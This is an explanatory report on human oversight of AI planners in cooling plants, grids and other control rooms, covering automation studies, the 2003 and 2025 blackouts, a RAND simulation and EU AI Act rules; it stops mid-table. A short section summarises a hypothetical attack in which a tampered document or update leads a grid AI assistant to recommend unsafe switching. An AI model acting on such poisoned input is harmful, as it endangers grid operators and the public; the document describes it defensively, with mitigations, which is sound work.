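| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages were in the predicted direction, though the workload results were mixed, with two of the 12 experiments finding strong increases. The trade-off also appeared steeper when designs went from analysing information to choosing actions. Among the six experiments that compared both kinds of design, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

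That figure matters for control rooms because advisory planners sit at the boundary, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1, and overlapping teams that included Onnasch and Manzey ran both.

Kendall's tau also measures how consistently the designs fall in order, not how far apart they are, so a two-second delay and a two-minute delay count the same if both are statistically significant. Differences that weren't significant counted as ties, which pulls the results of small experiments towards zero whatever the real effect. The meta-analysis is decent evidence that a trade-off exists, but a grid operator can't use it to estimate how many more failures people would mishandle.

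Most of the participants were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four experiments that used other people and found little support for the trade-off in them. While the automation worked, airline pilots in one experiment did better with more of it, military staff in another did worse, and the other two experiments showed no significant differences. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it showed no significant loss. One of the others had just six participants. This is a good reason to doubt that the result carries over to professionals, but it isn't evidence that it doesn't.

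### Nuclear control rooms

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked for better evidence in four earlier simulator studies of nuclear power plants. The studies ran realistic scenarios in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room.

In the first study, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators who weren't used to this kind of automation had to help when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of what the plant was doing. They found 17 probable cases, examined each with experts, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

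The second study, from 1998, exposed a problem with the concept of levels of automation. Plant experts had sorted six scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the controllers, protection systems and people had done, and found that different reasonable formulas could justify almost any classification. In a real plant, the amount of automation varies with the kind of task. That counts against using a single level to predict how a crew will perform, and makes the trade-off harder to test.

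The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written operating procedure a computer carried out. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. Judging from the reported statistics, that study had only about six participants, who worked alone. One slide describes them as mostly engineers and another as licensed operators.

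The argument has centred on the last study, Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked through procedures with four degrees of automation, from fully manual upwards, and in each scenario a valve failed to close. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose, contrary to the lumberjack prediction.

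Jamieson and Skraaning report an effect size of 0.30 for situation awareness. This is a partial eta-squared, the share of the variation that the degree of automation accounts for once other measured factors are set aside, and it describes a straight-line trend across the four degrees. For the overall comparison, which was of borderline statistical significance, their test statistic gives an effect size of about 0.11. The operators' own ratings showed a stronger effect in the opposite direction. With more automation, they reported worse cooperation with the system (0.41) and more trouble from being out of the loop (0.20).

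Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important was that the valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. A tool that helps crews manage faults should help them with a stuck valve. The lumberjack prediction is about what happens when the tool itself crashes, recommends a wrong step or leaves out something critical.

They also argued that the awareness measure was poor because it recorded which plant measurements operators considered important, and someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Their other complaints were that Jamieson and Skraaning played down the operators' ratings, tested too few crews, and had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

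With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences, so it would usually miss a moderate effect. The crews had also met a stuck valve by the end of their first scenario, so later stuck valves can't have surprised them much.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and maintained that designers lack evidence for the trade-off in complex work. This is a fair but limited claim about the burden of proof. But Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open and point out that aviation accident reports often mention loss of awareness as a possible cause.

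For a plant run by an AI planner, the two sides are partly answering different questions. When a pump fails and the planner is working, more automation may well help the operator, which is consistent with the nuclear results. When the planner itself is wrong, the laboratory results are more relevant, and they suggest the operator will have trouble. But the operator sees the same symptom in both cases, such as rising water temperature, and has to work out which case it is.

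### Grid, railway and air traffic operators

Grid operators may have more skill to lose than nuclear crews, because they still make many of the decisions themselves. Mussi and colleagues describe engineers who explore possible actions by hand, check them in a simulator and have few tools that suggest any. An AI assistant would take over some of the work that keeps their skills fresh.

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested an assistant called ACAT in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. ACAT used a neural network to recommend ways of keeping a grid within its limits if a piece of equipment failed. It was at an early stage of development and had been trained on a single grid with a fixed layout.

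They give an example of how operators reason without automated recommendations. A simulation shows that losing one line would drop the voltage at a substation to 80 percent of normal. The rules require action within 15 minutes, including disconnecting customers if voltage might collapse. The operator looks for nearby equipment that could support the voltage and finds none. The nearest generator is off, so the operator asks for it to start. Even with it running, the voltage would be under 92 percent, and there are no other generators nearby, so some customers have to lose power. An operator who receives "disconnect load at this substation" as a recommendation can skip all of these checks, including any that would have shown the advice to be wrong.

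The pilot used seven scenarios at three levels of difficulty, each run once with ACAT's recommendation and once without. Wenskovitch and colleagues recorded how long each solution took, how many changes it made to the grid, and how far equipment remained outside its limits. They also measured workload and trust with questionnaires and used variation in the time between heartbeats as a second indicator of mental load.

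These are sensible measures, but with only one participant, the effect of the tool can't be separated from that person's habits. The participant also met every scenario twice, which gives the second attempt some advantage, even on a different day. The experiment varied whether a recommendation was present, not whether it was correct, so it wasn't designed to measure how often operators catch bad advice. A pilot of this size can reveal that a screen is confusing or that a recommendation makes no sense to an expert, but it can't support any claim about operators in general. Wenskovitch and colleagues present it mainly as a demonstration of their method.

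Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, asked Nordic grid operators how their work was changing. The 15 who answered described a more volatile power system that needs more active balancing. They regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of past experience with too many tools and with outdated systems.

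This doesn't quite match Bainbridge's picture of a bored operator watching the automation. Operators who expect busier shifts may get plenty of practice, at least until the automation takes over balancing too, but busy operators have less time to check its advice.

A sample of 15 operators is more useful for finding concerns than for estimating how common they are. If a fifth of all operators share a concern, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one of 15 chosen at random has it. But if 10 of the 15 agreed with a statement, the share of all operators who agree could plausibly be from 38 to 88 percent. Volunteers aren't a random sample, which adds to the uncertainty. The questionnaire also recorded attitudes, and an operator who distrusts a tool may still follow its recommendations during a night shift.

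The proposals for railways have little evidence behind them so far. Mussi and colleagues, who include people from the Swiss and German railways, want dispatchers and AI to learn from each other over time. They acknowledge that real examples of this mutual learning remain limited, and their paper sets out use cases and requirements but includes no trial with dispatchers.

Air traffic researchers have studied failures more. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, from 2026, describes a 24-minute simulation in three equal parts. Participants worked first with high automation, then with the tools controllers use today, and finally with high automation that malfunctioned. The sector held more than 15 aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts to resolve at once. This simulation is closer to the situation that matters because the automation itself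 fails. But the malfunction always came last, so tiredness and practice could also have affected performance in that part.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used a larger sample, assigning 204 students to simulated air traffic control, half with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one. Groups of 102 give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is far smaller than a study of eight crews could detect. However, the participants were students working for course credit or a small payment. Recruiting 204 licensed controllers would be hard, so researchers in this field have to choose between a large sample and professional operators, and the field needs both kinds of experiment.

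### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Tools that offer several options, such as TenneT's GridOptions, leave the choice of action with the operator. The meta-analysis gives this approach some support, since keeping people involved in choosing seemed to protect their performance after a breakdown, but that finding rests on the two experiments behind the −0.90. Offering options protects against only some mistakes. A careful operator can compare one bad plan with four good ones, but the comparison won't reveal a wrong demand forecast that all five plans share.

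Bainbridge also expected people who follow advice to respond more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and to get no practice at thinking. She cites a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

Warnings when the AI is unsure could direct operators' attention to the plans that need it. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 20 are bad, and a warning appears for 80 percent of the bad plans and 5 percent of the good ones. Operators get 65 warnings, of which 16 are justified. They can review those 65 plans carefully instead of skimming all 1,000. But the other 4 bad plans are among the 935 without a warning, and operators who trust the warnings will hardly look at those.

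The hidden mistakes may also be the worst, because networks trained on the same data, like those in the Trane trials, can all be wrong with high confidence. A warning based on an independent check, such as a second model or a separate sensor, would catch some of these mistakes.

In its slides on the subject, NASA recommends explanations because transparency supports situation awareness, which can reduce the greater problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. Bainbridge went further, writing that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. Few owners of a cooling plant would accept a slower and simpler planner for this reason, though it might be worthwhile on a grid.

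The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Explanations can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. A planner with the wrong outside temperature can give a clear and logical explanation for a bad setpoint. That explanation helps only if it includes the temperature and the operator happens to know that the temperature is wrong.

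Manual practice follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift. If a planner saves 10 percent of a plant's energy and operators run the plant themselves for half an hour in each eight-hour shift, the saving falls to about 9.4 percent. That reduction seems well worth accepting for a chiller plant that responds slowly. The practice maintains basic skills, but it mostly takes place in normal conditions, when nobody needs to take over.

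A more elaborate version changes the amount of automation according to the operator's state. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that hands tasks back to controllers when their vigilance drops. At the lower level of automation, they have to resolve conflicts themselves, and the screen highlights any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles (about 12 seconds at 450 knots) since they last looked at it. However, the system gives controllers more to do when they are least alert. That might work when attention declines gradually during a quiet period, but it would be risky in an emergency.

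Simulator drills can let operators practice for emergencies that don't arise in ordinary shifts. Bainbridge recommended frequent practice on realistic simulators for failures that demand a fast response, and cheaper simulators for learning how a plant behaves. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it odd to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on those operators to supply intelligence.

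A drill on automation failures needs a list of the ways the automation can fail. Skraaning and Jamieson have proposed one with three broad groups. A component or a piece of the program can fail by itself. The automation can work as designed but go wrong because of something around it, such as a faulty sensor. Or there can be a mismatch between the person and the automation, for instance about which mode is on. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a complementary classification based on whether a task depends on practised skill, rules or deeper knowledge. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses the limits of the concept of automation failure as people define the system more broadly.

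For a cooling plant, the first group would include a planner that stops sending commands, which is easy to notice. The second would include a thermometer that reads 2°F too high, which is much harder to notice because every command looks reasonable. Bainbridge pointed out that good automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Most drill time should go to faults that are hard to notice.

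None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let participants experience a failure during training, although earlier research had found that such experience affects how people use automation. The measured losses may therefore be larger than a well-trained crew would suffer. Bainbridge expected the best automated systems to require the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. A company that buys a planner to cut staff costs may not have budgeted for this training.

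### What should an oversight test measure?

A company that relies on operators to catch its planner's mistakes can test whether they do. The test would put bad plans or setpoints among good ones in a simulator, and record four things:

- *Detection rate*: the share of bad plans that the operator notices.
- *Time to intervene*: how long the operator takes to act, compared with the last time to decide.
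- *Correctness of the intervention*: whether the action leaves the plant safe.
- *Needless overrides*: the share of good plans that the operator rejects or changes.

The detection rate alone can overstate how often a crew prevents harm. Suppose a crew sees 40 bad plans. It notices 32 of them, acts in time on 24 of those, and takes the right action on 18 of the 24. The detection rate is 80 percent, but the crew has prevented harm from only 45 percent of the bad plans. If most of the failures come from acting too late, the company needs earlier warnings or plans with more time to spare. If most come from wrong actions, the crew needs more practice.

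Needless overrides matter because an operator who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Say the crew overrode 9 of the 360 good plans, or 2.5 percent. That sounds low, but bad plans are much rarer in service than in a test. Let *p* be the share of plans that are bad, *r* the share of those that the crew corrects, *B* the harm from a bad plan, *o* the share of good plans that the crew overrides, and *C* the cost of a needless override. Ignoring wages, the crew's interventions do more good than harm when

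*prB* > (1 − *p*)*oC*

If one plan in 1,000 is bad, *r* = 0.45 and *o* = 0.025, a bad plan has to do at least 56 times as much harm as a needless override for overrides to be worthwhile. A bad plan on a grid probably does, because it could start a cascade. It may not in a cooling plant that already has good limits and a reliable fallback, where only small energy savings are at stake.

A test will usually overstate how well operators catch the automation's mistakes. People check every plan closely when one in ten is bad, but when one in 1,000 is bad, they have seen hundreds of good plans in a row, which creates the conditions for the inattention that Bainbridge described. Operators are also much less prepared for the first failure than for the second. A realistic test therefore needs a long run without faults, followed by an unannounced fault, and each operator can be tested this way only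 once.

Strong evidence therefore requires many operators. If 30 operators each face one unexpected failure and all 30 catch it, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10 percent. A utility with a dozen operators can't run even that test alone, so companies with similar control rooms would have to agree on common scenarios and pool their results.

Testers should also run the same failures with nobody in the control room, leaving the safety filter, the protection system and the fallback to handle them alone. Suppose these automatic safeguards stop 35 of the 40 bad plans. If the crew catches only plans among those 35, it adds nothing to safety in that test, however high its detection rate. If it catches three of the other five, those three catches are the best argument for keeping people in the control room.

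## What goes wrong between the layers?

A layered system can fail because the operator misses a bad plan, but it can also fail when every controller does its own job correctly, because of what passes between them. The measurements sent to the layer above may be out of date. Suppose the data link from a chiller freezes at 2 p.m., when the water is at 42°F. The planner keeps receiving that reading, calculates that there is spare capacity, and stops a second chiller just as the building heats up.

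A higher layer may send a target that the layer below cannot reach. If a planner sets a target of 40°F on a day when the chiller can only reach 43°F, the compressor runs at full capacity and the integral term in the PID formula adds 3 degrees of error every minute. After two hours, the total is 360 degree-minutes. When the weather cools, the controller overshoots, because cancelling that total takes three hours at 2 degrees below the setpoint. Engineers call this windup and prevent it by freezing the integral while the actuator is at its limit. This fixes the low-level controller, but a planner that isn't notified of the missed target will keep sending it.

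Two controllers can also work against each other. If one unit heats a room to 21°C while another cools it to 20°C, both may run all day. The room stays comfortable, so no alarm sounds, and the only sign of the problem is a higher energy bill.

Operators can be wrong about which mode the planner is in. An operator who thinks it is in advisory mode types in a new setpoint, and five minutes later the planner, still in closed-loop mode, overwrites it. If the operator thinks the planner is in closed-loop mode when it is only advising, nobody is choosing setpoints. A single fault can also disable both the planner and its safeguard, for instance when the planner and the safety filter run on the same server.

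All five of these failures happened in one afternoon in 2003.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. AI played no part in it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to the area around Cleveland and Akron, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional coordinator called MISO monitored FirstEnergy and several of its neighbours.

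| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's model of the grid stops matching its measurements |
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit in northern Ohio shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarm program fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44 percent of its limit |
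| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects, at 88 percent |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and disconnects, at 93 percent of its emergency limit |
| 15:42 | An operator tells FirstEnergy's IT staff that the computers aren't updating |
| About 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins |
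| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down |

FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and to a neighbouring utility, AEP, but the program that turned measurements into alarms had frozen. When the main server failed, the software moved automatically to the backup with the alarm program still frozen, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Nothing alerted the operators that the alarms had stopped, so they assumed nothing was wrong. AEP phoned at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that without any alarms there was no sign of a problem. The IT staff, who had received automatic messages about the servers, restarted one at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

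MISO's state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to work out the flow on every line, had failed because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and corrected the problem by about 13:00, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. When somebody noticed at about 14:40, the program failed again because a second line had disconnected by then and the model still included it. The tools were not fully back in service until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

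At 15:35, AEP asked another coordinator, PJM, to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power trades to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and the line failed about six minutes after the request. The investigators later calculated that the cut would have made little difference anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

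Once the cascade began, the protection systems helped spread it. A relay disconnects a line when it detects the low voltage and high current of a short circuit. The heavy flows that afternoon produced the same readings at many relays, so each one disconnected its own line to protect it, which pushed the power onto other lines.

People had about an hour to prevent the blackout. After 15:05, the grid could no longer withstand every possible single failure, and the reliability rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct that. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout, which cut off 61,800 megawatts. But FirstEnergy had few breakers that operators could open remotely to disconnect customers, so people would have had to do much of the switching on site. If that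 had taken 20 minutes, for example, they would have had to decide by about 15:46, a minute after the supervisor spoke to his manager.

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers, but no simulator training in recognising an emergency. The official report lists MISO's staff among those authorised to take emergency action, but elsewhere says that MISO lacked clear authority. An operator who sees the danger may hesitate if it is unclear whether they have the authority to act.

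A separate monitoring program, with or without AI, might have noticed that lines were out of service, since the measurements were still good. If it had run on FirstEnergy's failed servers, it would have stopped with them at 14:54. The first three lines to fail were all within their limits, and would probably have stayed in service if FirstEnergy had trimmed the trees much earlier.

### Leveson's method, applied to one command

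Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such failures in advance. It starts from the observation that accidents can happen without any component breaking, because a controller gives a command that is wrong for the situation. Analysts draw the control loops and ask, for each command, when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for the wrong length of time. For the command "disconnect 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron", the list of dangerous cases might begin like this:

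| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the grid needs it | The Sammis–Star line overloads and the blackout spreads, as in 2003 |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | A false reading shows an overload, and homes and hospitals lose power for nothing |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Crews finish switching at 16:10, after the cascade has begun |
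| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Customers reconnect while the lines are still out, and the overload returns |

The next step is to work out how each case could arise. Leveson emphasizes that the controller's picture of the plant can be wrong, whether the controller is a person or a program. In 2003 the operators believed the grid was healthy because they had heard no alarms. This suggests requiring that something alert them when the alarm system stops. The third row suggests fitting more breakers that operators can open remotely.

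Another remedy for the danger in the first row is automatic equipment that disconnects customers when voltage falls too far, which FirstEnergy did not have. But automatic disconnection makes the danger in the second row more likely, since the equipment can act on a false reading before anyone questions it. STPA gives no probabilities, so analysts can't use it to determine which danger is worse, and they can list only the situations they think of. It still suits AI planners quite well, because analysts need to know which commands the planner can send and what information it receives, but not how its neural network chooses.

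### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout, which had nothing to do with AI, left far less time at the end. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a combination of factors let voltage rise too high, causing the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

Some equipment on an alternating-current grid takes in energy and returns it many times a second. Engineers call this flow reactive power, and use it to control voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Generators and shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid, can absorb it, which pulls the voltage down. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place, so a voltage problem has to be corrected nearby.

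Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed account of the panel's findings, including the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power flows oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation involves much of continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
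| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The operators' response to the oscillations helped create the conditions for the collapse. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage had also dipped at times during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors that they would soon need.

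Many wind and solar plants then made the rise worse. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Suppose a solar plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output drops to 60 megawatts, it absorbs only 12, and the 8 units it no longer absorbs push the voltage up. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, so they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. When a plant disconnected completely, it absorbed nothing, so the voltage rose further and the next plant disconnected.

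Conventional power stations were supposed to control voltage more actively, but several failed to absorb as much reactive power as required, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. pv magazine reports that the grid's operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators supplied. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some disconnected below those limits because their owners had set the protection to trip at too low a voltage.

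The automatic defences worked as designed but didn't help, because they disconnect customers when frequency falls, and the cause here was high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises voltage further. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid, although some commentators blamed a shortage of it.

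An operator had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, then another 22 seconds before the loss of synchronism. Shunt reactors could have absorbed much more reactive power, since only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. But staff had to connect them manually and had no time to decide which to use and switch them in. The panel recommends making this automatic, which is sensible because a person who has to notice a rise, choose a reactor and connect it within a minute will usually be too late.

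People could have done more in the preceding minutes if they had been able to see how little reactive power was in reserve. They could have done much more in the preceding years, when they chose the voltage range, the fixed proportion for renewables, the protection settings and the manual switches.

Accounts differ on who chose badly. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that a series of events took the grid far beyond the N-1 standard. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that a Spanish official investigation blamed errors at conventional power stations and "bad planning" by the grid operator. The European panel deliberately assigned no liability. Red Eléctrica is right that many things failed, but the failures were not independent. If dozens of plants disconnect at similar voltages, one rise in voltage can disconnect them all, and a standard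 based on single failures will underestimate the danger.

### RAND's simulated grid

AI planners could fail together in a similar way if many companies used them at once. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulated a grid in which a growing number of participants had AI. They adapted a model from 2020 with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, companies that manage the consumption of many customers, choose how much to use. The score for the whole grid, which the paper calls social welfare, is roughly

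benefits of consumption − costs of generation − λ × |supply − demand|

where λ is large, so that any mismatch is expensive. At each step, the program picks one player at random to change its action, unless a simulated network fault has cut that player off. The chance that the player picks action *a* is

exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / ∑exp(*T* × *u*(*a*′))

where *u* is the player's own payoff, the sum covers every available action, and a higher *T* makes the best action more likely. Bad actions stay possible. If *T* is 1 and a player has two options with payoffs of 0 and −3, it picks the worse one about 5 percent of the time. Over 100 such choices, at least one mistake is almost certain.

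Tapia and colleagues gave AI-enabled players one of four advantages at a time: acting more often, losing their connection less often, picking the best action more reliably, or choosing from a wider range of actions. Players without AI could make only small changes to what they were already doing. For each setting, the team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps, with between 1 and 12 AI-enabled players of each kind.

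Only the wider range of actions caused a decline. With one or three AI-enabled generators and the same number of aggregators, the grid ended with an average score of about −15,000, close to the best possible. With more of each, the score improved faster at first, but a growing number of runs dropped to about −4.5 million and stayed there. One AI-enabled player would make a rare, large mistake, and the next player often couldn't compensate or made another mistake. Players without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct.

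The grid was protected by a rule that let some players move only in small steps, and the rule would have worked whether those players were people or AI. In the original model, every player could choose any action and AI was not distinguished from other players, yet many of RAND's runs fell to the same low score. A person free to make large changes would have been as disruptive as an AI. When the team restricted the AI to small steps, the score settled at around −970,000, which is far better than the collapse but well short of the best result, so the restriction also limited how well the grid performed.

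RAND's popular summary claims more than the paper does. It describes the players as "grid operators" and suggests that those without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. The players in the model are companies that produce or manage power, not control-room staff, and they don't try to interpret each other's moves. The model also doesn't include line overloads or cascades. Tapia and colleagues, who call their findings suggestive, could not fully reproduce the 2020 results they built on.

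They recommend human oversight, or keeping AI in less critical positions. Their simulations better support their other suggestion, limiting the AI's range of actions, because the simulations didn't include a person reviewing decisions. A cap on how far a planner may move a setpoint at each step would be simple to add to a safety filter. The Iberian panel made a related recommendation, that generators change their output more smoothly. But a cap can also block a large correction that the grid needs, so designers would have to exempt the fallback and the protection system.

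### Attacks, and the record of AI accidents

Attackers can cause some of these failures. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid whose operators use an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. Someone tampers with a document or software update that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time accepts the recommendation, and other programs then reuse the false information. This can happen without any device failing.

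Shared suppliers add to the danger because one corrupted update can reach every utility that uses the same model. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what the AI can access and change, isolating it from other systems, requiring human approval at set points, and keeping a way to undo its actions. Each measure reduces the damage from a compromised planner, even if nobody knows how the attacker got in.

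Their grid scenario is hypothetical, and well-documented real cases from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Companies and researchers who have published results from live AI control of cooling plants report no outage or damage caused by it, but trial reports are weaker evidence on this than accident investigations. On high-voltage grids, the planners have mostly run in simulators or given advice, so they have had little opportunity to cause an accident directly.

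Nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how much AI is in use. New York's regulators say the extent of AI in the state's utility operations is unclear, according to Utility Dive. Suppose AI planners had run plants for a total of 100 years without a known accident. The true rate could still be as high as 3 accidents per 100 plant-years, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If only one accident in five became public, the rate could be as high as 15. Having few known accidents is therefore weak evidence that AI control is safe, and it isn't evidence that companies are hiding accidents, since a small number of well-protected systems could easily have had none.

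Investigators might also miss the AI's part in an accident. A low-level controller carries out a bad setpoint in the same way whether it came from a planner, an operator or a faulty sensor, so investigators may not be able to tell the source from the damage, such as an overheated server or a disconnected line. After nearly a year of work on the Iberian blackout, the panel still could not explain why some of the 208 megawatts of small wind and solar plants lost in the final minute had disconnected. To establish whether an AI planner caused an accident, investigators would need a log of who or what sent each command, the measurements it was based on, and the active mode at the time.

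## What do regulators and grid rules require?

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs and human oversight for some AI systems in infrastructure, but it may not cover most of the planners now in use. North America's binding grid standards give people the authority to act, but they weren't written with AI in mind. The most specific advice on AI in control rooms came from security agencies in December 2025 and is voluntary.

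| Text | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Law, but not yet applicable | Companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them |
| European Commission's guidelines on what is high-risk | Draft of May 2026, not binding | Nobody, though regulators will probably follow them |
| NERC's reliability standards | Binding | Grid companies registered with NERC |
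| NERC's guidelines and white papers | Voluntary | Nobody |
| December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology | Voluntary | Nobody |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licence conditions | Binding | Owners of nuclear power stations |

### When AI counts as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include, under Annex III, AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, such AI is high-risk only if the company using it is a "critical entity", meaning that its government has designated it under a separate EU directive as a provider of essential services. The same program can be high-risk at one water company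 and unregulated at another that hasn't been designated. A designated company doesn't have to tell its software supplier about its status, and can instead ask for high-risk compliance when it invites bids.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation, the provider (the company that supplies the AI) determines the intended purpose, and a system meant solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation has no safety function.

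A planner that sets the pressure in a town's water pipes to save pumping energy has no safety function, because its purpose is optimisation. It might still qualify, because if it fails and the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks and endanger people. The recital about optimisation explains only what a safety function is and doesn't remove the test based on failure.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came out two months before the new definition and are narrower. According to McCann FitzGerald, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and one that only improves performance or cost is excluded. The water planner would probably be excluded on that reading.

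The examples in the Commission's draft guidelines are hard to reconcile. An AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. A program that warns the control room of a coming outage is also excluded, partly because it doesn't act by itself. Yet the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the same guidelines, human involvement doesn't rule out high-risk status, because only the intended purpose counts. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability, but excludes such forecasts because the link to any harm is indirect.

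*Recital 55* of the AI Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI that spots heavy objects on weak bridges, and compares it to an emergency button. This description fits an alarm or a trip well but a planner poorly. As a plant comes to depend more on its planner, the planner fits the description less, even though its failure would do more harm.

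Applied to the kinds of system described in earlier sections, the draft would probably give these results, assuming a designated company in each case:

| System | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand | Not high-risk | The draft lists it as an example |
| Planner that cuts a cloud data centre's cooling energy | Probably not high-risk | Its purpose is optimisation |
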